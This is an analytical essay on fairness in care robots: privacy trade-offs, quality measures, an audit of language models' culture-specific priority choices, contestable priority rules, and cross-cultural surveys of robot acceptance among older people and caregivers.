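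Partial privacy would cause a different problem. If the designer deliberately gave the profile robot the right label only 70 per cent of the time, it would treat 38 of the 100 residents as members of group B, but 24 of those 38 would belong to group A. Most of the people who got B's greetings and songs would therefore find them odd.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that strong privacy makes a system less useful when its task requires information about groups, and they cite research in which added noise harmed minorities most. Scrambling the robot's other data can also make outcomes less equal. In one of their examples, two groups fare equally well on average before the scrambling, but afterwards one does four times as well as the other. The independence requirement is also hard to meet in a care home. Liu and colleagues suggest removing whatever is linked to the sensitive information, but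 for Mrs Mehta that would include her first language.

Withholding a resident's background from the robot is still a good remedy where background should make no difference, such as in how often the robot checks on them. For songs and greetings, it avoids the risk of stereotyping but makes the robot default to the habits of the majority. For medicine, Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend recording race and ethnicity to check how well the software serves each group, keeping them out of its predictions unless they demonstrably help, and telling people which use they are agreeing to. The same compromise would keep the gap between groups measurable in a care home.

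### Who measures quality

Every criterion that compares quality between groups needs a number for quality, and the choice of number can decide which group appears to be at a disadvantage. Suppose a robot completes 90 per cent of the tasks that members of group A give it, and they enjoy 60 per cent of their conversations with it. For group B, the figures are 70 and 85 per cent. If the maker weights tasks at 0.8 and conversations at 0.2, A scores 84 and B scores 73. With the weights reversed, A scores 66 and B scores 82.

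One solution is to weight each group's score by what its members value. If A cares mostly about tasks and B mostly about conversation, they score 84 and 82, and the gap almost disappears. But this builds a cultural profile into the measure. A maker could excuse poor speech recognition for a whole group by claiming that its members mainly want companionship, and if one of them wanted her pills on time, her complaint would count for little.

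A safer approach is to let each resident decide how much weight each measure gets, but to keep a few measures that no weighting can offset. For every resident, these should include whether the robot understood a request for water or a report of pain. They should also include how many times she had to repeat herself, which an observer can count without asking what she values.

Even residents' own ratings can mislead. Some people give high marks out of politeness, as residents in the CARESSES trial may have done with the control robot, and some expect so little that poor service pleases them. If one group tends to rate everything generously, comparing its average with another group's can hide a real gap in service. Asking the same resident to rate two versions of the robot removes most of this problem, because her generosity affects both ratings. That comparison can show which version suits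 her better, but not whether she is served as well as other residents.

The robot's maker has an interest in choosing measures on which the robot does well, and staff may value a quiet resident more than a contented one. Families know a resident's history but are not present when the resident uses the robot. Residents with advanced dementia cannot fill in a questionnaire, so an observer has to judge from their faces and behaviour whether they are enjoying themselves. An observer from another culture may misread them, just as the robot does.

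## Whether a robot should adopt local views on whom to help first

A care robot may serve a resident well once it reaches her but still make her wait longer than her neighbours. The order in which it serves people concerns their claims to help, while its greetings, physical distance and topics of conversation are matters of manners. If the robot greets Mrs Mehta with a namaste, hardly anyone else is affected, and she can tell it to stop if she dislikes it. But if she and Mr Clarke both want the robot at once, helping one of them means making the other wait.

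The case for adapting a robot's manners doesn't extend easily to deciding whom it helps first. Adapted manners are supposed to suit the user better, and if the robot guesses wrong, she can tell it how she wants to be addressed. But if the robot asks Mrs Mehta whether she would like to go first, she may well say yes, and so may Mr Clarke. Her wishes can't settle the order, because it also affects how long he waits.

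The robot still needs a rule for whom to help first, and people in different countries disagree about which rule is right. A designer might hope that a language model already reflects the local view.

### An audit of four language models

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) uses nine test situations in which a robot can help only one side, three each in care, education and public services. In the care situations, the robot had to choose between one resident with dementia and three, between a distressed child and a grandparent with dementia, and between a chief executive and a homeless patient who both needed therapy after surgery. Each prompt specified that either side would suffer about equally if it was not helped.

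The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Each answered in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. There were four kinds of prompt. The first described only the situation. The second also named the country and included an instruction to make decisions that reflected local values. The third added an instruction to reason step by step, and the fourth added a description of the country's usual priorities and possible exceptions. Each combination was run 100 times, for a total of 9 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 100 = 57,600 decisions.

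Ng and Kasneci compared the decisions with the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing someone. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected about 40 million choices from 2.3 million people. They measured a country's preference for the young, for example, as the difference in the probability of being spared between young and old characters. The game's website rescales this to run from 0 to 1:

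score = (country's preference − weakest country's preference) / (strongest − weakest)

| Preference for | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many over few | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher over lower status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan scored 0 because it had the weakest preference for saving more people, but its players were still 37 percentage points more likely to spare the larger group. Ng and Kasneci describe a score of 0.5 as the median country, although the formula puts 0.5 halfway between the weakest and strongest preferences, which may not be the median.

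The share of runs in which a model helps the larger group is not on the same scale as this score, so Ng and Kasneci compared only the order of the countries. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is

*τ* = (pairs of countries in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Suppose a model helps the larger group in 90 per cent of runs for the United States, 85 for China, 80 for Mexico and 70 for Japan. Of the six possible pairs of countries, five are in the right order and one, China and Mexico, is not, so *τ* is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A model that gives every country the same answer scores 0.

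### What the models did

Across all 864 pairs, *τ* was 0.086, so the models barely followed the differences between countries. Mistral Large had the highest *τ*, at 0.315, and DeepSeek R1's was slightly below zero. In just over half of the combinations, a model made the same choice in all 100 runs.

Ng and Kasneci report that calibration was nearly twice as strong for decisions in Western languages. By their criteria, 31 per cent of English and 32 per cent of Spanish results were well calibrated, compared with 19 per cent of Chinese and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. A result qualified if it was mostly in the right order relative to the other countries and the model favoured the many, the young or the higher-status person in at least half of its runs. The second condition is harder to meet for China and Japan, because a model that correctly shows these preferences less often for those countries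 can easily fall below half.

Without this condition, the gap disappears. From the published counts, 44 per cent of Japanese results were in the right order, compared with 40 per cent of Spanish, 39 per cent of English and 37 per cent of Chinese results. The headline result is therefore not evidence that the models know less about how Japan differs from other countries, although the condition is there for a reason, since all four populations do favour the many, the young and the higher-status on average. About two thirds of the well-calibrated English and Spanish results also came from models that made the same choice in at least 96 of 100 runs, and got the order right only because their answers for other countries were less extreme.

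In some cases, the choice of model mattered more than the country. When the questions were about status and in English, DeepSeek R1 helped the higher-status person in 3 per cent of runs on average, and Gemini did so in 90 per cent. GPT-4o often helped the homeless patient every time in the care situation, but at a station it usually helped a celebrity before an ordinary traveller. A home that buys a robot would probably not know which of these policies it follows.

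Naming the country in the prompt left *τ* unchanged at 0.051, and adding step-by-step reasoning lowered it to −0.079. Adding the description of local priorities raised it to 0.319, but that description was written to match the Moral Machine scores, so the improvement shows mainly that models can use the answer when a designer supplies it. With the description, the share of results in the right order rose from 31 to 81 per cent for status but fell from 46 to 25 per cent for choices between many people and few. GPT-4o did not improve.

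The audit's design also has a weakness. Option A was always the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status, so a model that prefers the label "A" would appear to have a moral view. Ng and Kasneci checked for this by subtracting the same amount from every result, which can hardly change the order of the countries. Swapping the options would have tested for it properly. Some models chose B in all 100 runs, so a preference for "A" cannot explain all the results.

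### Problems with the benchmark

Even a perfect score would mean only that a model's answers matched those of Moral Machine players. These players chose to take part, and their numbers ranged from 101 to 448,125 per country across the 130 countries analysed. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive. They think the players resemble the tech-savvy people likely to adopt driverless cars early. Care home residents seem unlikely to fit that description.

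The game also made players choose one group over the other. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans and Britons similar questions, but offered some of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. On the question of men or women, 87.7 per cent of those who had to choose saved the women, while 97.9 per cent of those offered equal treatment chose it. Equal treatment was the most popular answer on every question except whether to save many people or few.

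In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team objected that "treat equally" sounds nicer than "kill". But they also reported how 585,531 players set their own priorities on sliders. These players still strongly preferred to save more people and younger people. The preference for people of higher status disappeared, and the most common setting on that slider was equality. The status scores are therefore the least trustworthy part of the benchmark.

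Nobody has shown that preferences about car crashes carry over to care, as Ng and Kasneci acknowledge. Vaccine allocation also differs from therapy, but it is a closer comparison than a car crash, and research on it suggests that the preference for higher-status people does not carry over. *Citizens from 13 countries share similar preferences for COVID-19 vaccine allocation priorities* reports a survey by Duch, Roope and colleagues, who asked 15,536 adults who should get a vaccine first. Respondents favoured people on lower incomes, as well as health workers, other key workers and those at high risk, and their views were similar in most of the countries.

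National averages, like cultural profiles, may not fit the individual user. The audit tied each language to one country, so it doesn't show whether Mrs Mehta's robot should use the score for Britain or for India, and she may disagree with both. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) proposes storing each user's own priorities instead. One fictional user, Bob, gives the most weight to people with a small child and slightly less to elderly people. This avoids relying on an average, but Bob's priorities don't entitle the robot to make someone else wait.

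All four models in the audit have since been superseded. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models agree more closely with human choices in the game, so newer ones might do better. However, closer agreement with people in general does not show that a model can distinguish between countries, and a model could also increase its agreement by favouring executives over homeless people more reliably.

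### If the local view favours high status

Even if the data were perfect and a population wanted the chief executive to have therapy before the homeless patient, a robot that followed this preference would make a man wait because he is poor. Awad and colleagues found that the preference for people of high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality, so a robot that followed local opinion would tend to favour the rich most where inequality was already greatest.

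Ng and Kasneci state that their scores describe populations and do not prescribe what robots should do. Buyers could easily forget this, because the labels, which run from "calibrated" to "rigidity", sound like judgments. A robot that gave the two patients an equal chance in every country would score about zero.

There is still a good case for local calibration. Bioethicists recognise several principles for sharing scarce treatment. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) lists them as maximising benefit, treating people equally, promoting instrumental value and putting the worst off first. These principles conflict, and reasonable people weigh them differently. If nobody consults the people affected, the robot will follow the preferences of its programmers or whatever its language model picked up in training. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on humanitarian aid, argues that coded rules about who gets help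 should reflect the judgement of many cultures, and that a person should make the final decision. People may also refuse to use a machine whose priorities they find repugnant, as Awad and colleagues point out about self-driving cars.

The case for fixed limits is that people disadvantaged by a local norm often have little say in it. *Prioritization preferences for COVID-19 vaccination are consistent across five countries* (Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) reports surveys in Brazil, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States, where the public considered citizens more deserving of a vaccine than non-citizens. A care robot that adopted this view would leave a resident without citizenship waiting for water while it helped citizens, and majority support for the view would not make her wait any easier. The German ethics commission on automated driving set such a limit in 2017, when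 it ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age, despite the public's wish to save children.

A care robot must consider some personal features, such as frailty and dementia, because they affect how urgently someone needs help. Wealth, ethnicity and citizenship do not, so the limits on local choice should rule them out and guarantee that urgent needs come first. Within those limits, local people can decide how to weigh the remaining principles, and "local" should mean the home rather than the nation.

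### How people react to unequal help

Experiments suggest that a robot's favouritism also affects how people get on with each other. In *Robot Assisted Tower Construction*, Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm hand out wooden blocks to people building a tower together. The way the arm divided the blocks affected how the 124 participants saw their relationship with their teammates, although it had no face and did not speak. *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2024), a summary of this and later experiments, adds that people who got more from a machine felt empowered over their teammates.

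In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024), 40 people played a two-minute video game against one robot while another robot, Nao, helped the players. When Nao helped both sides equally, participants rated its fairness at 3.48 out of 5. When it helped only one side for half of the game, the rating fell to about 1.6, whether the favouritism came early or late. Participants whom Nao favoured felt closer to it and rated it slightly fairer than the others did, but the difference in fairness ratings was not statistically significant.

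These participants were mostly in their twenties, and the rival was a machine. A resident who depends on a robot every day might mind much more, or might be used to waiting. Still, the results suggest that a home should not count on later equal treatment to repair the damage. It also cannot rely on a formula to predict what residents will find fair. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) found signs that a fairness measure based on people's abilities may not match how fair the sharing of tasks feels to those doing them, though its two user studies had only six and seven participants.

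### Guardrails that users can contest

Ng's workshop paper *Designing for Disagreement* (March 2026) proposes a way to handle disagreements about whom to help first without asking a language model to resolve them. The organisation that runs the robot approves a short menu of priority rules, such as urgent needs first or first come, first served, and excludes discriminatory ones. Authorised staff then choose one rule for a shift or a place. Users cannot change the rule, but they can challenge a particular decision.

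Ng gives the example of a robot guide at a busy station, where staff have selected the rule "urgent needs first". A tourist asks for directions just as someone in distress reports a lost wallet. The robot helps the distressed person, tells the tourist which rule it is using, and promises to help him next. If he objects, by voice or with a button, he gets a short explanation and can ask for a member of staff. The robot records the rule, the delay and the complaint so that someone can review them.

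Nobody has tested the design with users yet. Ng notes that some people may find it harder than others to complain, and that users may trust a clearly stated rule too readily. The design also depends on the organisation to draw up a good menu. Its main advantage over an adaptive model is that a resident's family can find out what the rule is and argue about it.

### One robot in a shared lounge

Suppose eleven English and five Gujarati residents share a lounge with one robot. Most of the English residents, including Mr Clarke, who is 79, think the robot should first help whoever asks first. Most of the Gujarati residents, including Mrs Mehta, who is 82, think it should first help the oldest. Both rules put Mrs Mehta first if she asks just before Mr Clarke, but they conflict if he asks just before her. The robot can greet each of them in the way they prefer, but in that case it cannot follow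 both rules about whom to help first.

Following the majority would give the English residents their rule every time. Going by age has a different fault, because Mrs Mehta will always be older than Mr Clarke, so he would always wait. The wait would matter a great deal if he needed the toilet, but hardly at all if the robot were saying good morning, and greeting the oldest person first may be a courtesy that everyone enjoys.

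Even a queue favours people whom the robot understands more often. Suppose it understands 60 per cent of Mrs Mehta's requests and 90 per cent of Mr Clarke's. They speak at the same moment and repeat themselves until the robot understands at least one of them. If it picks at random when it understands both, it will help Mr Clarke first about two times in three. Putting urgent needs first has the same weakness, since the robot has to understand what Mrs Mehta needs.

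In group activities, a robot may have to choose between what most residents want and what a few want. Twelve residents, including Mrs Mehta, want a quiz in the afternoon, and the other four want devotional songs. A robot that always sides with the larger group will never play the songs. If it divides sixteen afternoons in proportion to the size of each group, four will go to songs. Ng and Kasneci's models could not do this because each decision stood alone, but in a care home the residents can nearly always take turns, or the robot can call a nurse.

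Under Ng's proposal, residents, families and staff could agree that the robot should handle urgent needs first, take other requests in order, and rotate activities. The robot could tell Mr Clarke that it is dealing with an urgent need and will come to him next, without telling the others in the lounge what the need is. Each chair would need a button so that residents the robot mishears can still join the queue or complain. Staff would also have to compare how long the English and Gujarati residents wait, counting from when they first ask rather than when the robot first understands them.

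## Acceptance of care robots across countries and ethnic groups

Some residents will not want a robot's help, even if it takes turns fairly. If Gujarati residents refuse it more often than English residents, a care home might conclude that Gujarati residents need a robot that behaves differently, or that the home can leave them out when it buys robots. Managers will probably base such conclusions on surveys, but most respondents have never used a care robot.

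### What counts as acceptance

A person accepts a care robot if they are willing to use it or actually use it. Acceptance differs from attitude, since someone may think highly of robots and still not want one in their bedroom. It also differs from trust, which means relying on the robot for something it could fail to do, such as reminding them to take their heart tablets. A resident may use a robot every week without liking or trusting it, because staff bring it to them.

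Many questionnaires obscure these differences. *UNRAQ* (2021), short for Users' Needs, Requirements and Abilities Questionnaire, presented 720 people with statements about a robot, including one that it should remind "the elderly" about medication. On average, 90 per cent agreed with the statements about the robot's assistive role. But only 273 respondents were 60 or over, so most were judging what would be good for older people, not for themselves.

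The wording of a question can affect the answer even when researchers ask about a person's own plans. *Positive Psychological Well-Being and Determinants of Social Robot Acceptability* (2026) asked patients with heart failure whether they would use a social robot if one became available to them. Other surveys ask whether people intend to use a robot within a year, and a person who wants one may answer no because she can't afford it.

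The review *Acceptance of AI-based assistive technologies for autonomy support among older adults* (2026) reports that actual use is lower than favourable answers suggest. But people who don't use a device have not necessarily rejected it. In a Chinese study of 5,790 older adults cited in the review, 11 per cent used an assistive device and 54 per cent said they did not need one. In a French study of 20 people, some thought their phones and electronic calendars already did what the robot offered.

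### Questionnaires and translation

The best-known measure of attitudes is the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues developed in Japan. People rate how far they agree with 14 statements about interacting with robots, robots' influence on society, and robots that have or show emotions. A high score means a negative attitude, but it doesn't show whether the person would refuse a particular robot.

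Technology acceptance models are meant to explain why people use a technology. In the original model, people who find a technology useful and easy to use intend to use it, and that intention leads to use. The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) adds the opinions of other people and "facilitating conditions", such as having the money and support to use the technology. The Almere model adapts this approach to older people and social robots, and adds trust, enjoyment, anxiety and whether the robot seems able to adjust to the user's needs.

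To compare countries, researchers need a score to mean the same thing in each language. A simple model of the answer to one question is

answer = *a* + *b* × attitude + noise

where *a* is how readily people agree with the statement whatever their attitude, and *b* is how strongly their answer depends on their attitude. Average scores are comparable only if *a* and *b* are about the same in both languages, a property called measurement invariance. If a translator replaces "fun" with a slightly milder word, *a* will rise, and speakers of that language will score higher with exactly the same attitude.

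A scale's structure can change in translation. In Portuguese and Polish versions of Nomura's scale, the statements fell into two groups instead of three, so researchers cannot directly compare the scores for each group of statements with the Japanese ones. Many papers report only Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the questions in a scale. Alpha cannot detect a shift in *a*, because it would stay the same if every Spanish speaker's answers rose by half a point.

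### Caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile

*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared 152 people in the United States who had worked in healthcare with 146 in Mexico and Chile. The participants, recruited through the paid online panel Prolific, watched videos of four robots: one that delivered supplies, one that lifted patients into bed, one that measured vital signs, and an exoskeleton that helped patients walk. The US participants answered in English and the others in Spanish, on scales from 1 to 7.

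The table shows the averages across the four robots. The last column gives the share of the variation in scores explained by the difference between the two groups.

| Measure | United States | Mexico and Chile | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected usefulness | 4.89 | 5.32 | 2.1% |
| Attitude to using the robot | 5.34 | 5.93 | 4.9% |
| Ethical judgement of the robot | 5.98 | 6.22 | 1.1% |
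| Confidence in being able to use it | 5.20 | 5.37 | 0.5% (not significant) |
| Intention to use it | 4.52 | 3.68 | 4.1% |

The Latin American caregivers had a warmer attitude towards robots but a weaker intention to use them, so which group "accepts robots more" depends on the measure. Neither difference is large enough to predict much about an individual. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen caregiver from Mexico or Chile would have a warmer attitude than a randomly chosen American caregiver about 65 per cent of the time.

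Two researchers, one a native speaker of each language, checked that the versions matched, and alpha was at least .80 for every scale in both languages. But Londoño and colleagues report no test of invariance, and a shift of 0.6 in *a* would be enough to produce the whole difference in attitude. A general tendency to choose higher numbers cannot explain the full pattern, because it would have raised the Spanish speakers' intention scores too.

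The intention questions asked whether people intended, planned or expected to use the robot in the next 12 or 24 months. A nurse in Chile whose hospital can't afford a robot should answer no, even if she wants one. Londoño and colleagues also suspect that money explains the result, since participants in Mexico and Chile often mentioned high costs and unequal access. Their questionnaire left out UTAUT's questions on facilitating conditions, which would have tested this explanation directly.

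The two groups also meant different things by fairness. Americans tended to worry about biased algorithms and training data, while Mexicans and Chileans mostly worried about who could afford a robot. Removing bias from the software would address only the first concern.

These results are weak evidence about whether an older Mexican or Chilean would want a companion robot, because they come from care workers and none of the four robots helps mainly by talking. Participants in both groups were sceptical about robots in psychiatric and children's wards, where patients might not understand what the robot was.

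### Japan, Ireland and Finland

*A comparative study to elucidate factors explaining willingness to use home-care robots* (Ide, Suwa and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from a survey of older people, family carers and professionals from 2018 and 2019. The answers came from 525 people in Japan, 163 in Ireland and 170 in Finland. The study looked for what distinguished willing from unwilling people within each country.

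Three things predicted willingness everywhere: interest in news about robots, a positive impression of robots, and willingness to take part in developing them. The table gives standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations willingness rises when a predictor rises by one standard deviation.

| Predictor | Japan | Ireland | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in news about robots | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
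| Positive impression of robots | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Willingness to take part in research and development | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

Unsurprisingly, people who like robots are more willing to use them. The coefficients also can't be used to rank countries by willingness, because interest in robot news could strongly predict willingness even in a country where hardly anyone was willing.

Some predictors were significant in only one country: design in Finland, convenience and help with moving around in Japan, and alerts to the family in Ireland. Ide and colleagues connect the Finnish result with the country's reputation for design. This may be right, but the questionnaire had 48 items and the researchers analysed each country separately, so an item could just reach significance in Finland and just miss it in Japan without any real difference between the countries.

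Robotics 24/7's *Care Robot Acceptance Tied to Ethical Perceptions, Report University Researchers* reports that Japanese respondents to this survey were the most willing to use care robots. But the national samples also differed in their mix of respondents. In the 2024 analysis, the Japanese sample was 60 per cent care professionals and 33 per cent older adults, while the Irish sample was 33 per cent care professionals and 62 per cent older adults. These groups may have different concerns, such as back strain for professionals and privacy for older adults.

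The analysis also dropped everyone who left the question about willingness blank. That removed three of the 528 Japanese respondents, ten of the 180 Finns and 133 of the 296 Irish (45 per cent). If people who did not clearly want a robot tended to skip the question, the remaining Irish respondents would appear more willing than the original sample was.

### Whether Japanese people are especially fond of robots

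A high approval rate for robots in one country does not show that its people are more accepting than others unless people elsewhere are asked the same question. Yet engineers and journalists often assume that Japanese people accept robots more readily than others do. *Effectiveness of Social Behaviors for Autonomous Wheelchair Robot to Support Elderly People* (2015), for example, cites surveys in which more than 60 per cent of older Japanese people approved of robots that give physical help as a sign that Japan is more accepting than the United States or Europe.

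In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes toward robots by giving Nomura's scale to 467 people from seven countries. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. The Americans had the most positive attitudes and the Mexicans the most negative, whereas Londoño and colleagues found the opposite order among caregivers. About half of the 467 people came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and neither study used anything close to a random sample of any nation. The ranking reversed between two studies with different samples and questions, so it is a poor basis for a cultural profile.

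In a recent survey in Japan, Achou and colleagues asked 4,314 people aged 55 to 75 to choose between two otherwise identical nursing homes (abstract quoted in Cowen, *Do the elderly prefer robotic care?*, 2026). In the first, people provided all the care. In the second, robots and other technology provided a substantial share of one kind of care, which the researchers picked at random from communication, monitoring and help with mobility. Sixty-five per cent preferred the second home, and on average respondents would pay 8 per cent above the usual fee for it.

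Respondents liked robots best for mobility, less for monitoring and least for communication. Socially assistive robots work by communicating, so support was lowest for the kind of robot this belief is usually about. People would still provide the rest of the care in the second home, so choosing it did not mean choosing to be looked after by machines.

Two American surveys used very different questions. Pew Research Center's *Americans' attitudes toward robot caregivers* reports a 2017 survey in which adults read about a robot that would live with an older person, do chores, dispense medicine and provide company. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed 825 people pictures of ElliQ and a similar device and asked whether a talking companion would make them feel less lonely. Nippon.com's *Over 80% of Japanese Would Welcome Robot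 Caregivers* reports a survey by a Tokyo care provider.

| Survey | Question | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Achou and colleagues, Japan | Do you prefer the home that uses robots for part of the care? | 65% |
| Tokyo care provider, Japan | Would you like to receive care from a robot? | 13% |
| Tokyo care provider, Japan | Would you accept it if someone recommended it? | a further 71% |
| Pew Research Center, United States | Would you be interested in a robot caregiver for yourself or a relative? | 41% |
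| Berridge and colleagues, United States | Would a talking companion make you less lonely? | 31% |

Comparing the first row with the last suggests that Japanese people were twice as keen on robots as Americans, while comparing the second row with the last suggests the reverse. Most of the people counted in the Japanese provider's headline figure of "over 80%" would go along with a recommendation, which may reflect their trust in whoever recommends the robot more than their feelings about it.

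Fewer people in Japan have experience with robots than the country's reputation suggests. Half of the 50 older Japanese people in *Understanding the Connection Among Ikigai, Well-Being, and Home Robot Acceptance* had seen a robot, counting toys, vacuum cleaners and factory machines, and seven had used one. The share of Japanese nursing homes with any kind of robot rose from 17.6 per cent in 2016 to 26 per cent in 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021).

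Care homes also use different technology from what people say they want. *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) reports that two thirds of Japanese residential facilities use a bed sensor every day, but only 9.1 per cent use a device that helps to lift or move residents. In Achou and colleagues' survey, by contrast, people preferred robots for mobility to robots for monitoring. Subsidies don't explain the difference, since they are more generous for lifting devices. Managers and staff, who decide what a home uses, may have different priorities from future residents. One caregiver in Londoño and colleagues' study complained that a robot for moving patients was slow and that somebody would still have to watch it.

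Ide and colleagues doubt that Japanese culture predisposes people to like robots. They cite research that found that government, industry and universities have promoted robots and tried to make society friendlier to them. If so, a favourable answer may partly reflect years of publicity and could change when the publicity does. Nationality may also be a poor measure of the cultural differences that do exist. Londoño and colleagues cite a study by Marchesi and colleagues in which people's own cultural values were a better predictor than nationality of how far they included robots socially.

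### Ethnic groups within one country

Comparing ethnic groups within one country avoids some of these problems, because people answer the same questions, usually in the same language and under the same health system. But far fewer researchers have made such comparisons. Pew found that White and Hispanic Americans were more interested in a robot caregiver than Black Americans. Its chapter on robot caregivers reports the direction of the difference but not the percentages, and does not adjust for other factors.

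Interest was also higher among men, people who had been to college, and people who had heard more about robot caregivers. Seventy per cent of those who had heard a lot about them were interested, compared with 48 per cent of those who had heard a little and 35 per cent of those who had heard nothing.

A simple calculation shows how much of an ethnic difference familiarity could produce. Suppose that 55 per cent of one group have heard nothing, 36 per cent a little and 9 per cent a lot. In the other group, the figures are 75, 22 and 3 per cent. If members of both groups are equally interested once they are equally familiar, Pew's percentages imply overall interest of

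(0.55 × 35) + (0.36 × 48) + (0.09 × 70) = 43 per cent

in the first group and 39 per cent in the second. The difference of four points would have nothing to do with what either group thinks of robots. It would also be a modest difference, so familiarity alone is unlikely to account for a very large one. And familiarity may be a result as well as a cause, since people who like the idea of robots read more about them.

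Sex differences in acceptance also vary between populations. Men were keener than women in Pew's survey, but women were slightly more positive than men in a Japanese survey of 4,890 people, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Study explores openness for home-care use* (2026). An adjustment for sex that is right for one population could therefore be wrong for another.

Berridge and colleagues' survey of 825 people is larger than most, but the differences it highlights concern age, gender and confidence with computers rather than ethnicity. Each additional year of age multiplied the odds of a more favourable answer about loneliness by 0.98, which reduces the odds by about a third over twenty years. Two ethnic groups with different average ages could therefore easily differ in their answers because of age alone.

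A representative survey of 825 US adults would include only about 100 Black people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 45 per cent in one group and 35 per cent in another, researchers would need around 370 people from each. If a smaller survey found no significant difference, that would be weak evidence that none existed. Interview studies are even smaller. *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home* (2023) had 11 participants, at least eight of whom were White.

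Very few surveys of care robots seem to have large Black, Hispanic, Asian or Indigenous samples. In Green and colleagues' study of voice assistants, 26 older Black Americans gave detailed reasons for their hopes and worries, but the study had no comparison group and was not designed to estimate how common those views are. The CARESSES trial included Indian and English residents but did not report their results separately. Nobody can therefore say confidently whether older British Gujaratis, for instance, are more or less willing than their neighbours to use a care robot.

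### Who answers and who takes part

Volunteers for robot research are not typical older people. *Between Fear and Trust* (2022) surveyed Israelis aged 65 and over about socially assistive robots. Of the 1,134 people approached, mostly through retirees' associations, websites and academic centres, 384 completed the survey online. Respondents averaged 15.4 years of education, and nearly all lived in the community rather than in care. Such surveys leave out older people who can't read well, have no computer or are too ill to answer.

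Uneven participation can create a difference between groups from nothing. Suppose 40 per cent of groups A and B would accept a robot. In A, half of everyone answers the survey, whatever they think. In B, 60 per cent of the willing people answer but only 20 per cent of the others. The survey will find acceptance of 40 per cent in A and

(0.4 × 0.6) / ((0.4 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.2)) = 67 per cent

in B. The opposite can happen if people with a grievance are the ones who take the trouble to reply.

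People's need for care and their experience with robots also affect how they answer surveys about care robots. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* found the difference named in its title when it compared people who depend on care with others. It also cites a review by Savela and colleagues, in which studies with real robots were more likely to find positive attitudes than studies that asked people to imagine one. If members of one ethnic group are healthier, or have had less chance to meet a robot, researchers may mistake the effect for a cultural dislike of robots.

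### From lower acceptance to a different robot

If a good survey finds that a group accepts care robots less than other people do, the right response depends on why. There could be any of several reasons, so the finding alone doesn't show that the group needs a robot with different manners.

| Possible reason | How to check | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Members of G have less experience of robots | Compare people with similar experience, or let them try one | A trial period without obligation |
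| They can't afford a robot or a good internet connection | Ask whether they would use it if it were free | A subsidy or loan |
| The robot understands them less well | Count errors and repeated requests | Better speech recognition |
| They distrust the organisation behind it | Ask whom they would trust with recordings | Control over their data and independent oversight |
| Its manners or topics don't suit them | Let the same people try two versions | Cultural adaptation |
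| They want people to care for them | Ask what care they would choose instead | Human carers |

Giving a group a culturally adapted robot makes sense only if the group's problem is with the robot's manners or topics of conversation. For other problems, adaptation could even make things worse. If Gujarati residents avoid the robot because it mishears them, greeting them with "Namaste" will not improve its speech recognition. If they worry about where its recordings go, a robot that knows their festivals may worry them more.

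Distrust needs careful handling, because designers may be tempted to treat it as a mistake to correct even when it is justified. Black Americans, for example, have good historical reasons to be wary of medical institutions. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, US government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. More people might accept a friendlier robot even if the organisation that owns it is no more trustworthy, and they would then be less protected than when they refused it.

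Past mistreatment can also make a robot more attractive. One American who told Pew she would be interested in a robot caregiver had worked in nursing homes, and said that human carers are biased and treat patients they dislike worse. A resident who has had a prejudiced carer may prefer a robot for the same reason.

Researchers usually adjust for age, education, income and experience to separate the effect of culture from other causes. The adjusted figure helps show whether people in similar circumstances differ by ethnicity. A provider who wants to know whom the robot will leave out also needs the unadjusted figure, because the adjusted one can mislead. If discrimination has kept many members of an ethnic group poor, and poverty keeps them from using robots, adjusting for income will remove the difference from the results even though those people still have no robot.

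### From lower acceptance to fewer robots

Giving a group fewer care robots is harder to justify than giving it different ones. Suppose 30 per cent of the group and 45 per cent of everyone else want a robot. If a provider offers robots only to people outside the group, the 30 per cent of members who want one go without, and 55 per cent of the people who are offered one refuse. The provider has to find out who wants a robot both inside and outside the group, and the percentages hardly help. If it asks everyone, the group may still end up with fewer robots because a smaller share of its members said yes, but nobody is left out because of what other members prefer.

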